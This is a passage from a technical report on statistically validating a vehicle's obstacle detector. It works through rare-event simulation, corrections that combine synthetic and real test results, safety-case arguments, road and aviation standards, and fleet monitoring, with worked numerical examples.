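Simulating scenes in their natural proportions would avoid the weighting but require far too many tests. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), plain random sampling (Monte Carlo simulation) needs a number of samples proportional to 1/P, where P is the failure probability. A standard error of 10 percent of P requires about 100/P samples.

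Importance sampling produces dangerous scenes more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so:

1. State the probability p(x) of each scene x in operation.
2. Choose a test distribution q(x) that makes dangerous scenes more frequent.
3. Draw n scenes from q(x) and run the detector on them.
4. Give each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), add up the weights and divide by n.

Suppose people in dark clothing at night make up one encounter in 1,000. The detector misses 1 percent of them and never fails otherwise, so its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Plain sampling would need about 10 million simulated encounters for a standard error of 10 percent. If half of the simulated encounters show such a person, 20,000 are enough. They will contain about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and

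100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 0.00001.

This 500-fold reduction depends on the tester knowing where the failures are. Suppose the detector also misses one ordinary obstacle in 100,000, which doubles the true rate to 2 in 100,000. Only 10,000 of the simulated encounters are ordinary, so they have about a 10 percent chance of including such a miss. Nine times out of ten, the estimate will be about half the true value. In most of the remaining cases, a single failure with a weight of 2 will raise the estimate to about 11 in 100,000. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling* also warns that estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions.

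Testers can attach a confidence level to a weighted estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), for example, proposes an estimator with guarantees for a limited number of samples. These guarantees cover sampling error, but not error from a wrong p(x).

Liu and colleagues propose an independent test for driverless vehicles that uses importance sampling. They build simulated traffic from recorded human driving, then make dangerous situations more frequent and weight the results to estimate the crash rate. They call the estimate unbiased, but this holds only for the simulated traffic.

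Some methods concentrate tests on failures without estimating a rate. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated situation where another vehicle cuts in. They disturbed the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position and counted collisions:

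| Method | Simulations | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 2,000 | 0% |
| Diffusion model trained on the most dangerous disturbances so far | 300 | 3.1% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards likely collisions | 300 | 94.6% |

None of the three percentages is a failure rate on the road. The 2,000 random runs without a collision support an upper limit of about 0.15 percent on the collision rate for this situation and disturbance model, far below the other two figures. To turn the other results into a rate, Warner and colleagues would have to weight each collision by how likely its disturbances were. The disturbance model also specifies the worst acceptable sensor rather than being based on measurements of a real one.

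The results are still impressive for finding faults. A simpler academic driving model had collided in 40.1 percent of the random runs, so the commercial planner was a much harder test. Reinforcement learning found many similar collisions, while the diffusion model found fewer, but they were more varied and more likely to occur. The researchers attributed five of the diffusion model's nine collisions to the planner and judged that the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other four.

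### Subset simulation

Subset simulation approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. It needs a score for how close each test came to failing. For the obstacle detector, the score could be the distance at which it first reports a person, with anything under 20 metres counting as a failure. The steps are:

1. Simulate 1,000 encounters in their operational proportions and find the tenth with the shortest detection distances. Suppose these are all under 70 metres.
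2. Use those 100 scenes as seeds. Change each one slightly, for example by making the clothing darker, and keep a change only if the distance stays under 70 metres. A further rule rejects some changes that make a scene less likely in operation, so that the new scenes keep their natural proportions.
3. When there are 1,000 scenes under 70 metres, find the worst tenth of these, and repeat until the limit reaches 20 metres.
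4. Multiply the shares from all the levels.

If three levels each keep 10 percent of the scenes and 20 percent of the last set fall below 20 metres, the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that keeping too small a share at each level would make every level a rare-event problem, while keeping too large a share would require too many levels.

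*SCARCE* (2026) states that the number of scenes needed for subset simulation grows with the logarithm of 1/P, where P is the failure probability, rather than with 1/P as in plain sampling. For a failure probability of one in a million, six levels of 1,000 scenes each would give a standard error of about 23 percent if all the scenes were independent. Plain sampling would need about 18 million scenes for the same precision. The actual reduction is smaller because scenes from the same seed resemble each other.

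The last level must also match the real failure. If a team stops at 25 metres because the simulation is slow, it has estimated the probability of late detection, which may be much higher than the probability of a miss.

Subset simulation may never reach a failure that occurs suddenly, with no series of slightly worse scenes leading up to it. A detector might mistake street art for a bus in this way. Scenes with many adjustable properties are also difficult for subset simulation. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing automated driving, practitioners said they already used similar techniques but found such high-dimensional scenarios a key limitation. Researchers have combined subset simulation with importance sampling to handle many dimensions and several failure regions, as in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*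 (2025).

Both techniques save simulations, but in the worked example even a million tests of the listed types barely changed the total.

### Risk estimation fidelity

A precise failure rate in a simulator may still be the wrong rate for the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a check called risk estimation fidelity, which compares the estimated rates themselves. Let θ̂ˢ be the pfs estimated from synthetic tests and θ̂ʳ the pfs estimated from real ones. A simulator has (ε, α) risk estimation fidelity if

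Pr(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε) > 1 − α.

The estimates differ because of sampling error in the simulated tests, sampling error in the real tests, and bias in the simulator. Running more simulated tests reduces only the first. Reducing the bias requires improving the simulator.

In their example, a failure is a near miss, the tolerance ε is 2 percentage points, and the required confidence is 95 percent:

| Stage | Near misses | Rate | Probability that the difference is within 2 points |
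|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 17 in 500 | 3.4% | |
| First simulator | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 0.83 |
| Same simulator, more tests | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 0.91 |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | Above 0.95 |

After the improved simulator passes, the testers run 50,000 more simulations and find 1,415 near misses, a rate of 2.83 percent with a confidence interval of 2.69 to 2.98 percent. But this interval applies only to the simulator. In the version of the paper accepted for a conference, Zhao and colleagues widen it by the tolerance of 2 percentage points on each side and get 0.7 to 5.0 percent for the real rate, with 90 percent confidence.

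The 500 real tests alone give a narrower 90 percent interval, about 2.1 to 4.7 percent, so in this example the 50,000 simulations added nothing to what the testers knew about the failure rate on the road. A smaller tolerance would make the simulations more useful, but certifying it would take more real tests.

Rare failures are a more serious problem for the check. If the detector fails in one encounter in 10,000, then 500 real tests have a 95 percent chance of containing no failures. A simulator in which the detector never fails would agree perfectly with those tests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They regard a failed check as good evidence that the simulator is inaccurate or the real sample is unrepresentative. A pass has to be combined with other evidence, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models.

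Similar miss rates can also come from different failures. In the 2,000-pair check, the miss rates were 2.0 and 2.9 percent, so the generator would pass with a tolerance of 2 points, even though it failed to reproduce 30 percent of the real misses. Zhao and colleagues do not intend their measure to replace comparisons of individual scenes.

### Correcting many synthetic results with a few real ones

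Instead of asking whether a simulator is good enough, a team can measure its error on a few real tests and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robot arms that pick up objects. They run n tests both in reality and in simulation, and N more in simulation only. The estimate is

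average of the N extra synthetic results + average of (real − synthetic) over the n pairs.

If the simulator overstates the failure rate, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate. The result is correct on average however inaccurate the simulator is, provided the pairs are a random sample of the situations the team cares about.

In the 2,000 pairs, the obstacle detector had 40 misses on the real versions and 58 on the synthetic ones, so the correction is −18/2,000, or −0.9 percentage points. If the developers render another 100,000 encounters of the same kind and the detector misses 3.1 percent of them, the corrected estimate is 2.2 percent.

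This is slightly less precise than the 2.0 percent estimate from the real encounters alone. The method helps only if the differences between paired results vary less than the real results do. Here the differences have a variance of 0.0209, compared with 0.0196 for the real results, because 42 pairs disagree and 40 real encounters are misses.

An older technique, the control variate, gives the synthetic results less influence when they are less reliable. With the best choice of influence and unlimited simulation, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and synthetic results. The correlation in the 2,000 pairs is 0.57, so the variance falls by about a third, as if the developers had nearly 3,000 real encounters. *Sim2Val* (2025) used this technique for automated driving, and its results show how much depends on the correlation:

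| Study | What the researchers measured | Correlation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues | Success of a robot trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% of real trials |
| Badithela and colleagues | Success of a more general robot model | 0.59 | Over 20% of real trials |
| Badithela and colleagues | The same model, from easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |
| *Sim2Val* | A car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections | Above 0.9 | 138 real episodes did the work of 807 |

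The robots got a score between 0 and 1 on every trial, and a car has a closest distance in every episode, so each pair provided information about the simulator's error. When the measurement is a rare failure, such as a detector missing an obstacle, most pairs provide much less information because the detector finds the obstacle both times. Badithela and colleagues also found that confidence intervals from control variates can be too narrow when there are few real tests.

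Exact pairs are not always necessary. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict real results from simulations, earlier software versions and data from other places, then corrects the predictions using real results kept out of training. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4 percent. The correction works however biased the other data are, but it still needs labelled real samples from the conditions in which the system will operate.

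### What each edge-case type has to supply

Among 2,000 pairs drawn at random from normal operation, only about two would be edge cases of any type, and the chance of including a particular type that occurs once in 100,000 encounters is 2 percent. To correct the failure probability for a particular type, the developers need real examples of that type, including enough failures to check whether the generator reproduces them.

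Synthetic tests do not reduce the number of real encounters needed to validate a detector that rarely fails. Without synthetic data, showing that the detector misses at most 1 percent of people in wheelchairs at night takes 299 real encounters. Even if the detector passes every synthetic test, it could still miss real people in cases where the generator does not reproduce the miss. Showing that such misses occur in at most 1 percent of encounters also takes 299 real encounters, each with a synthetic counterpart.

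A team can get around this by borrowing information from other types. For example, it could assume that the generator's error is the same for wheelchairs as for pedestrians, and estimate it from the pedestrians. Before the paired methods in the table, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) tried a related idea in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*. Their method, 3S testing, trains a generative model on the whole real test set and uses it to produce extra examples of small groups. The model can learn general patterns from the large groups and apply them to the small ones.

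The tests mainly used tables of medical and financial records. For groups defined by two attributes, such as young women, the average error in the estimated performance was 11.90 with synthetic data and 20.29 with the real test data alone. The synthetic records contained no new observations, so the improvement came from patterns the groups shared.

Edge cases are a harder test of this idea, because a detector often fails on them where they differ from the common pattern. Van Breugel and colleagues also warn that their method may fail with only a handful of samples, and 37 of the detector's types have only one sample.

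## Assembling and reviewing the coverage argument

The obstacle detector's developers now have a list of edge-case types, several coverage figures, a comparison of synthetic and real results, and an estimated failure rate. A safety case connects these to the conclusion that the detector is safe enough, in steps a reviewer can check.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a trustworthy fact such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Disputes about coverage are mostly about the argument. A reviewer may accept that the detector missed 20 of 1,000 rendered obstacles and still doubt that we can infer much from this about how it performs on the road.

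### A safety case for the obstacle detector

Suppose the vehicle's hazard analysis allows the detector to miss up to one obstacle in 1,000 encounters. The top claim is then that version 1 of the detector misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000 encounters within its ODD. The developers support this claim with five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The list of edge cases is adequate | 63 types, and an upper limit of 0.0009 on the missing mass | Reviewers overlooked no edge cases, encounters are independent, and traffic has not changed since the recording |
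| The tests reached the listed conditions | Tests of all 63 types and all 240 combinations of ODD conditions, 40 of them only in rendered images | The examples of each condition vary as much as real ones do |
| Synthetic results carry over to the road | 2,000 matched pairs, in which the generator failed to reproduce 12 of 40 real misses | The generator is no worse on types with few or no real examples |
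| The remaining failure rate is acceptable | Test results weighted by how often each situation occurs | The frequencies in the recording also hold in operation |
| The vehicle handles surprises | Tests of a monitor that slows the vehicle when an image looks unfamiliar, and a plan for reviewing fleet data | The vehicle slows down in time, and reviewers notice new types |

The top claim needs all five, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for a gap in another.

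Writing the assumptions next to the evidence also shows what the developers must redo when something changes. If the fleet moves to a city with heavy snow, they need new evidence about the list of types and their frequencies. The matched pairs remain valid for the conditions they cover, as long as the detector has not changed.

### Splitting a failure target

The sub-claim about the failure rate contains most of the mathematics. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) found that safety cases usually support such a claim with test results alone and discuss other factors only in words. It proposes quantifying those factors too.

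One example is a network that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. A dangerous failure occurs when the network misses a stop sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The probability of this must be at most 0.002, with 99.99 percent confidence. If the network is never used anywhere else and the test data are perfect, testing is enough to show this. With 100,000 images of stop signs, the network has to miss fewer than 149.

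But a car can drive into France, and Germany can change the design of its signs. If p_out is the probability that the network is working outside its intended scope, then

P(failure) = P(failure | in scope) × (1 − p_out) + P(failure | out of scope) × p_out.

Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails there. If the probability of an out-of-scope input, p_out, is 0.0005, it is subtracted from the overall failure limit of 0.002, and the tests have to support a limit of 0.0015 within the scope.

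Two kinds of warning can win back some of this. Let d be the share of in-scope failures that a monitor flags, and d_out the share of out-of-scope uses that the vehicle recognises. The formula becomes

P(failure without a warning) ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out − d) + p_out × (1 − d_out),

where p_test is the upper limit from the tests. In the example, the monitor flags 85 of about 200 failures, which supports a value of at least 0.30 for d. Trips abroad make up half of the out-of-scope use, and a GPS receiver recognises 99 percent of them, so d_out is 0.495.

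The calculation also has to allow for failures hidden by wrong labels. Kläs and colleagues cautiously assume that every wrong label hides one, so

P(failure | in scope) ≤ P(failure recorded in the test) + p_label,

where p_label is the share of wrong labels. This table gives the highest failure rate that the tests may show, as an upper confidence limit:

| Factors in the argument | Perfect labels | One label in 1,000 wrong |
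|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Plus use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Plus a monitor for failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Plus the GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

One wrong label in 1,000 uses up half of the target. With testing alone, the network must then miss fewer than 64 signs instead of fewer than 149. Kläs and colleagues report that in most real projects, making the data good enough to ignore such errors would cost far more than is practicable.

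The exact factor for in-scope failures is (1 − p_out)(1 − d), which is slightly larger than the one in the published formula. The difference is only about three in 10 million here, but it would matter if out-of-scope use were common.

Testing the monitor is also difficult in practice because a good network produces few failures. If there were only 20 failures and the monitor flagged nine, the supported value of d would drop from 30 to about 11 percent, even though the monitor flagged a slightly larger share of failures.

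Kläs and colleagues say that statistics alone usually cannot supply p_out, so experts have to estimate it from fleet data and experience. They also let p_out rise over time as signs and streets change. The safety case therefore expires when p_out exceeds the value used in the calculation.

They also require test data that represent real use, but wrong labels are the only shortcoming they quantify. A team that relies on synthetic tests has to add its own allowance for the generator's errors.

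The same approach works for the obstacle detector. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 happens outside the ODD and that one label in 10,000 is wrong. Both values are invented, and showing that the label error rate is that low would require rechecking about 30,000 labels and finding no errors. The other limits come from the weighted failure rate, with the upper limit for the missing mass.

| Source of missed obstacles | Upper limit per million encounters |
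|---|---|
| Ordinary encounters | 100 |
| Listed edge-case types | 18 |
| Unseen types | 900 |
| Use outside the ODD | 100 |
| Misses hidden by wrong labels | 100 |
| Total | 1,218 |

The figure of 1,218 exceeds the top claim's limit of 1,000, so the safety case fails. More rendered tests of the listed types could reduce it by at most 18, to 1,200. The developers would do better to record more driving, narrow the ODD, or show that the vehicle copes with unfamiliar situations.

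### AMLAS and a template for perception

AMLAS, a process from the University of York, covers the development of a learned component from scope and safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. At each stage, the development team produces evidence and an argument for the safety case. According to Kläs and colleagues, the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the team must justify and document any shortfall.

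*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes how an earlier study derived such requirements for a pedestrian detector. The vehicle must stop at a crossing when a pedestrian is using it, so the detector must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. The data must then include a "sufficient range" of environmental conditions within the ODD. AMLAS requires the team to argue that the range is sufficient, but what counts as sufficient is a matter of judgement.

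Salay and colleagues are more concerned with the step from the component to the vehicle. They quote sample claims from another template, one about crashes per million miles and one about the share of images in which a network correctly identifies traffic lights. Nothing in that template connects the two. Their own template, ISCaP, makes the connection as follows:

1. Set a limit on the probability of a crash caused by a perception error.
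2. Divide these crashes into patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with a sequence of errors that would cause a crash in it, such as waiting to turn left and failing to detect an oncoming car for several images in a row.
3. For each pattern, set limits on how often the situation occurs, how often the errors occur in it, and how often a crash follows.
4. Divide the error rate by conditions that affect only perception.
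5. Convert the result into error rates for single images, which testers can measure.

Every step except the measurement is a mathematical deduction, so a reviewer can check how a higher error rate would affect the crash rate.

A dangerous pattern for the obstacle detector might be to miss an obstacle in at least 30 percent of the images taken within 20 metres of it. Suppose the detector misses obstacles in 0.1 percent of such images on average, and every approach to an obstacle produces the same number of images. At most one approach in 300 can fit the pattern, because any more would push the average above 0.1 percent. This limit holds even if misses cluster in consecutive images, as they probably do.

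ISCaP assumes that the rest of the vehicle works as designed. It also depends on the claim that the error patterns include every dangerous sequence of errors, which analysts have to support with their own analysis and experiments. The list of patterns may therefore be incomplete, just as the list of edge cases is.

### What the road-vehicle standards ask

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous ones is low enough. They don't have to show that no unknown scenarios exist, which would be impossible. For the obstacle detector, the missing mass is evidence about the unknown scenarios, but it also includes situations the detector would handle well.

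*Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024), a thesis submitted in 2022, pointed out that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, explains how to ensure the safety of machine learning. ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification that covers safety requirements, data sets and safety arguments for AI in road vehicles. ISO can issue this type of document faster than a full standard.

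UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It lists topics that the case has to address but does not set a pass mark for road performance. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the case's claims still hold in operation.

All three documents allow simulation, and none specifies what share of the tests may be synthetic. The developer has to justify relying on the simulated results. Matched pairs are one possible form of evidence for this.

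### What the European aviation regulator asks

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, gives more specific guidance in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). These objectives matter most for a coverage argument:

| Objective | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-01 | Collect data that match the ODD |
| DM-07 | Verify the data, including their completeness, representativeness and accuracy |
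| LM-12 | Check that the trained model is stable throughout the ODD, including edge and corner cases |
| LM-13 | Check that it is robust in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, and on out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs |

To check completeness, a developer can divide the ODD into cells and count the data points in each, much like the coverage metrics for VerticalCAS. EASA acknowledges that reliable information about how often things occur in the ODD is hard to get, so the assessment usually needs extensive expert judgement. It advises developers to set requirements for a statistical method before choosing one, to avoid justifying a result after the fact.

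Under stated conditions, EASA allows developers to use synthetic data to fill gaps in completeness or representativeness. The test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data point with the training or validation set.

The exception is a surrogate model, a network that reproduces the results of another model. Its test set may come entirely from a high-fidelity model. VerticalCAS qualifies because its networks reproduce a table. A camera-based obstacle detector is not a surrogate, so the test set for a comparable aviation system would normally need real images at its core.

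EASA also asks for a guaranteed limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than it did in development. It concedes that for neural networks, theoretical limits are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data, but a large separate test set can provide a tighter limit. If the developer changes the data or the training after a failed test, the old test set may no longer be valid, and the developer may need a new one.

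The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the proposal was published in November 2025 and that comments closed in March 2026. In September the agency had not yet responded to them, and a second proposal is to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the rules will at first limit how critical an AI system may be and exclude continuous learning in safety-related systems.

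EASA (2026) has also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, on which comments closed on 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Handling surprises becomes more important in such systems, because there may be no pilot on board to notice them.

### Counting new types in operation

The missing mass predicts how often the fleet will encounter new types, so fleet data can test it. If unseen types have a total probability of 0.00037 per encounter, 10,000 encounters should produce at most 3.7 new types on average. The number of new types per 10,000 encounters falls in the 100-type population as the fleet discovers more of the missing types, but stays at about ten in the million-type population.

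Before deployment, the developers should decide how many new types would require them to reopen the safety case. The table gives two possible thresholds and the chance of reaching each, for the estimated missing mass and for the higher value in the million-type population.

| Encounters reviewed | New types that reopen the case | Chance if the missing mass is 0.00037 | Chance if it is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
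| 10,000 | 8 | 3.5% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 48 | About 5% | Almost 100% |

The smaller sample gives an earlier warning but is less reliable. If the developers repeated the 10,000-encounter check ten times and the missing mass stayed at 0.00037, they would have about a 30 percent chance of at least one false alarm. An unnecessary review is a much smaller problem than a fleet that regularly meets situations nobody has tested.

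Finding even one new type of edge case should reopen the coverage argument if the detector fails on it and the failure could kill someone.

Setting the level in advance prevents the developers from explaining away an awkward result. They also need to separate types by the same rules they used in the original recording. If they would have listed a skateboarder separately before deployment but count one as a "pedestrian" afterward, the count will be too low.

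Finding new types still depends on people, and the most reliable way is to review a random sample of encounters. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 of the fleet's million encounters and find eight new types. The rate is eight in 10,000, which reopens the case. Dividing by the full million would give a rate 100 times too low.

Reviewers can find new types of edge case much faster by looking at emergency braking events and customer complaints. These events are not a random sample, though, so they can add to the list of known types but can't be used to estimate a rate.

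Once the developers retrain the detector on a new type, they need a new version of the safety case, with evidence from the new network. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of approved versions so that oversight bodies can trace what changed. Their proposal covers AI systems in general, but changes to a frequently updated detector also need to be traceable.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Reviewing fleet data reveals a new type of edge case only after a vehicle has encountered it. An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the training data while the vehicle is driving. If an input looks unfamiliar, the vehicle can slow down or hand over control.

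*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the problem with a network that reads traffic signs for a car sold in Europe. Unlike a Chinese sign, a rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may have had too few images to learn it. The network may also fail to learn another sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. These failures can occur on images that look much like the training data, which makes them harder for an out-of-distribution detector to find.

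For example, the obstacle detector could miss a person in dark clothing in front of a dark wall. The monitor may still classify the image as familiar, because most of it shows an ordinary street at night.

Kläs and colleagues recommend using out-of-distribution detectors but think it questionable to give them credit in a calculation. Developers have representative data only from inside the scope. They can use this data to measure false alarms, and benchmarks to compare methods, but neither is enough to estimate the share of all out-of-scope inputs that a detector would catch. By contrast, developers can estimate how often a GPS check recognises a border crossing.

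This objection is weaker for unseen types inside the ODD. The 37 types seen only once can again stand in for them. The developers can remove each one from the data in turn, set up the monitor without it, and check whether the monitor flags it. If the monitor flags 20 of the 37, the developers can be 95 percent confident that it would flag at least 39 percent of encounters with unseen types. The test is valid only if nobody has used these 37 recordings to tune the monitor.

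If the vehicle responds safely to every flagged encounter, the limit for unseen types falls from 900 to 549 misses per million encounters, and the total falls from 1,218 to 867, below the 1,000 that the top claim allows. This margin leaves some room for error in the synthetic results, since real failures on the listed types could be about eight times as frequent as the upper limit from the synthetic tests before the total reached 1,000.

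Even if the total passes, including four statistical limits instead of three lowers the guaranteed confidence from 85 to 80 percent, and that assumes the two invented values are correct. The total can also hide a serious weakness. If the detector missed every person in a wheelchair at night, this would add only about ten misses per million encounters, and the top claim would still hold. The safety case therefore needs separate limits for types that involve vulnerable people.

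False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it flags 1 percent of ordinary encounters, 100,000 encounters produce about 1,000 false alarms and perhaps 20 correct ones. With one encounter every two miles, each vehicle would slow down needlessly about once every 200 miles. A less sensitive monitor would cause fewer needless slowdowns but also flag fewer unseen types, and the total could rise above 1,000 again.

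Vehicles can also monitor known conditions directly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed such a system for self-parking cars. It measures conditions such as light, rain and fog, then updates the confidence in the object detector using a Bayesian network, which models how the conditions affect each other and the result.

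They also use simulation to refine the limits of the ODD, but an engineer should check the results. Read literally, one of the learned rules permits driving at over 56 kilometres per hour in heavy rain if visibility is below about 2,600 metres, but not if visibility is better. A rule like this probably reflects the particular simulations that produced it.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer of a coverage argument can start with these questions. A bad sign does not prove that the system is unsafe, but the developers should have to explain it before the reviewer accepts the claim.

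| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| What is the denominator of each coverage figure? | A percentage appears without its total, or the total changed after the tests |
| Who settled the list of types, and when? | The team merged or removed types after seeing the final results |
| What did the team exclude as impossible or irrelevant? | Nobody recorded the exclusions or the reasons for them |
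| How many types appear exactly once in the real data? | Nobody knows, or the count includes synthetic images or repeated recordings of one event |
| Which conditions have real examples? | One coverage figure combines recorded and rendered cases |
| Where do the type frequencies come from? | They come from the generator, or every type has the same weight |
| Does the generator reproduce the detector's known misses? | The evidence is that the images look realistic, or that the average failure rates agree |
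| Did the same generator supply training and test images? | No independent generator or real test set confirms the result |
| What failure rate does the team assume for unseen types? | The calculation leaves them out, or assumes a low rate without evidence |
| Which numbers are expert estimates? | The top claim fails if one of them doubles, and nobody can say where it came from |
| Which version of the network produced the results? | Some results come from an earlier version, with no argument that they still apply |
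| How often does the monitor miss unfamiliar inputs? | The team reports only false alarms or a benchmark ranking |
| How does the team calculate the rate of new types in operation? | It divides by all encounters although people reviewed only some of them |
| What would reopen the safety case? | The team set no level in advance, or nobody has the authority to restrict the fleet |
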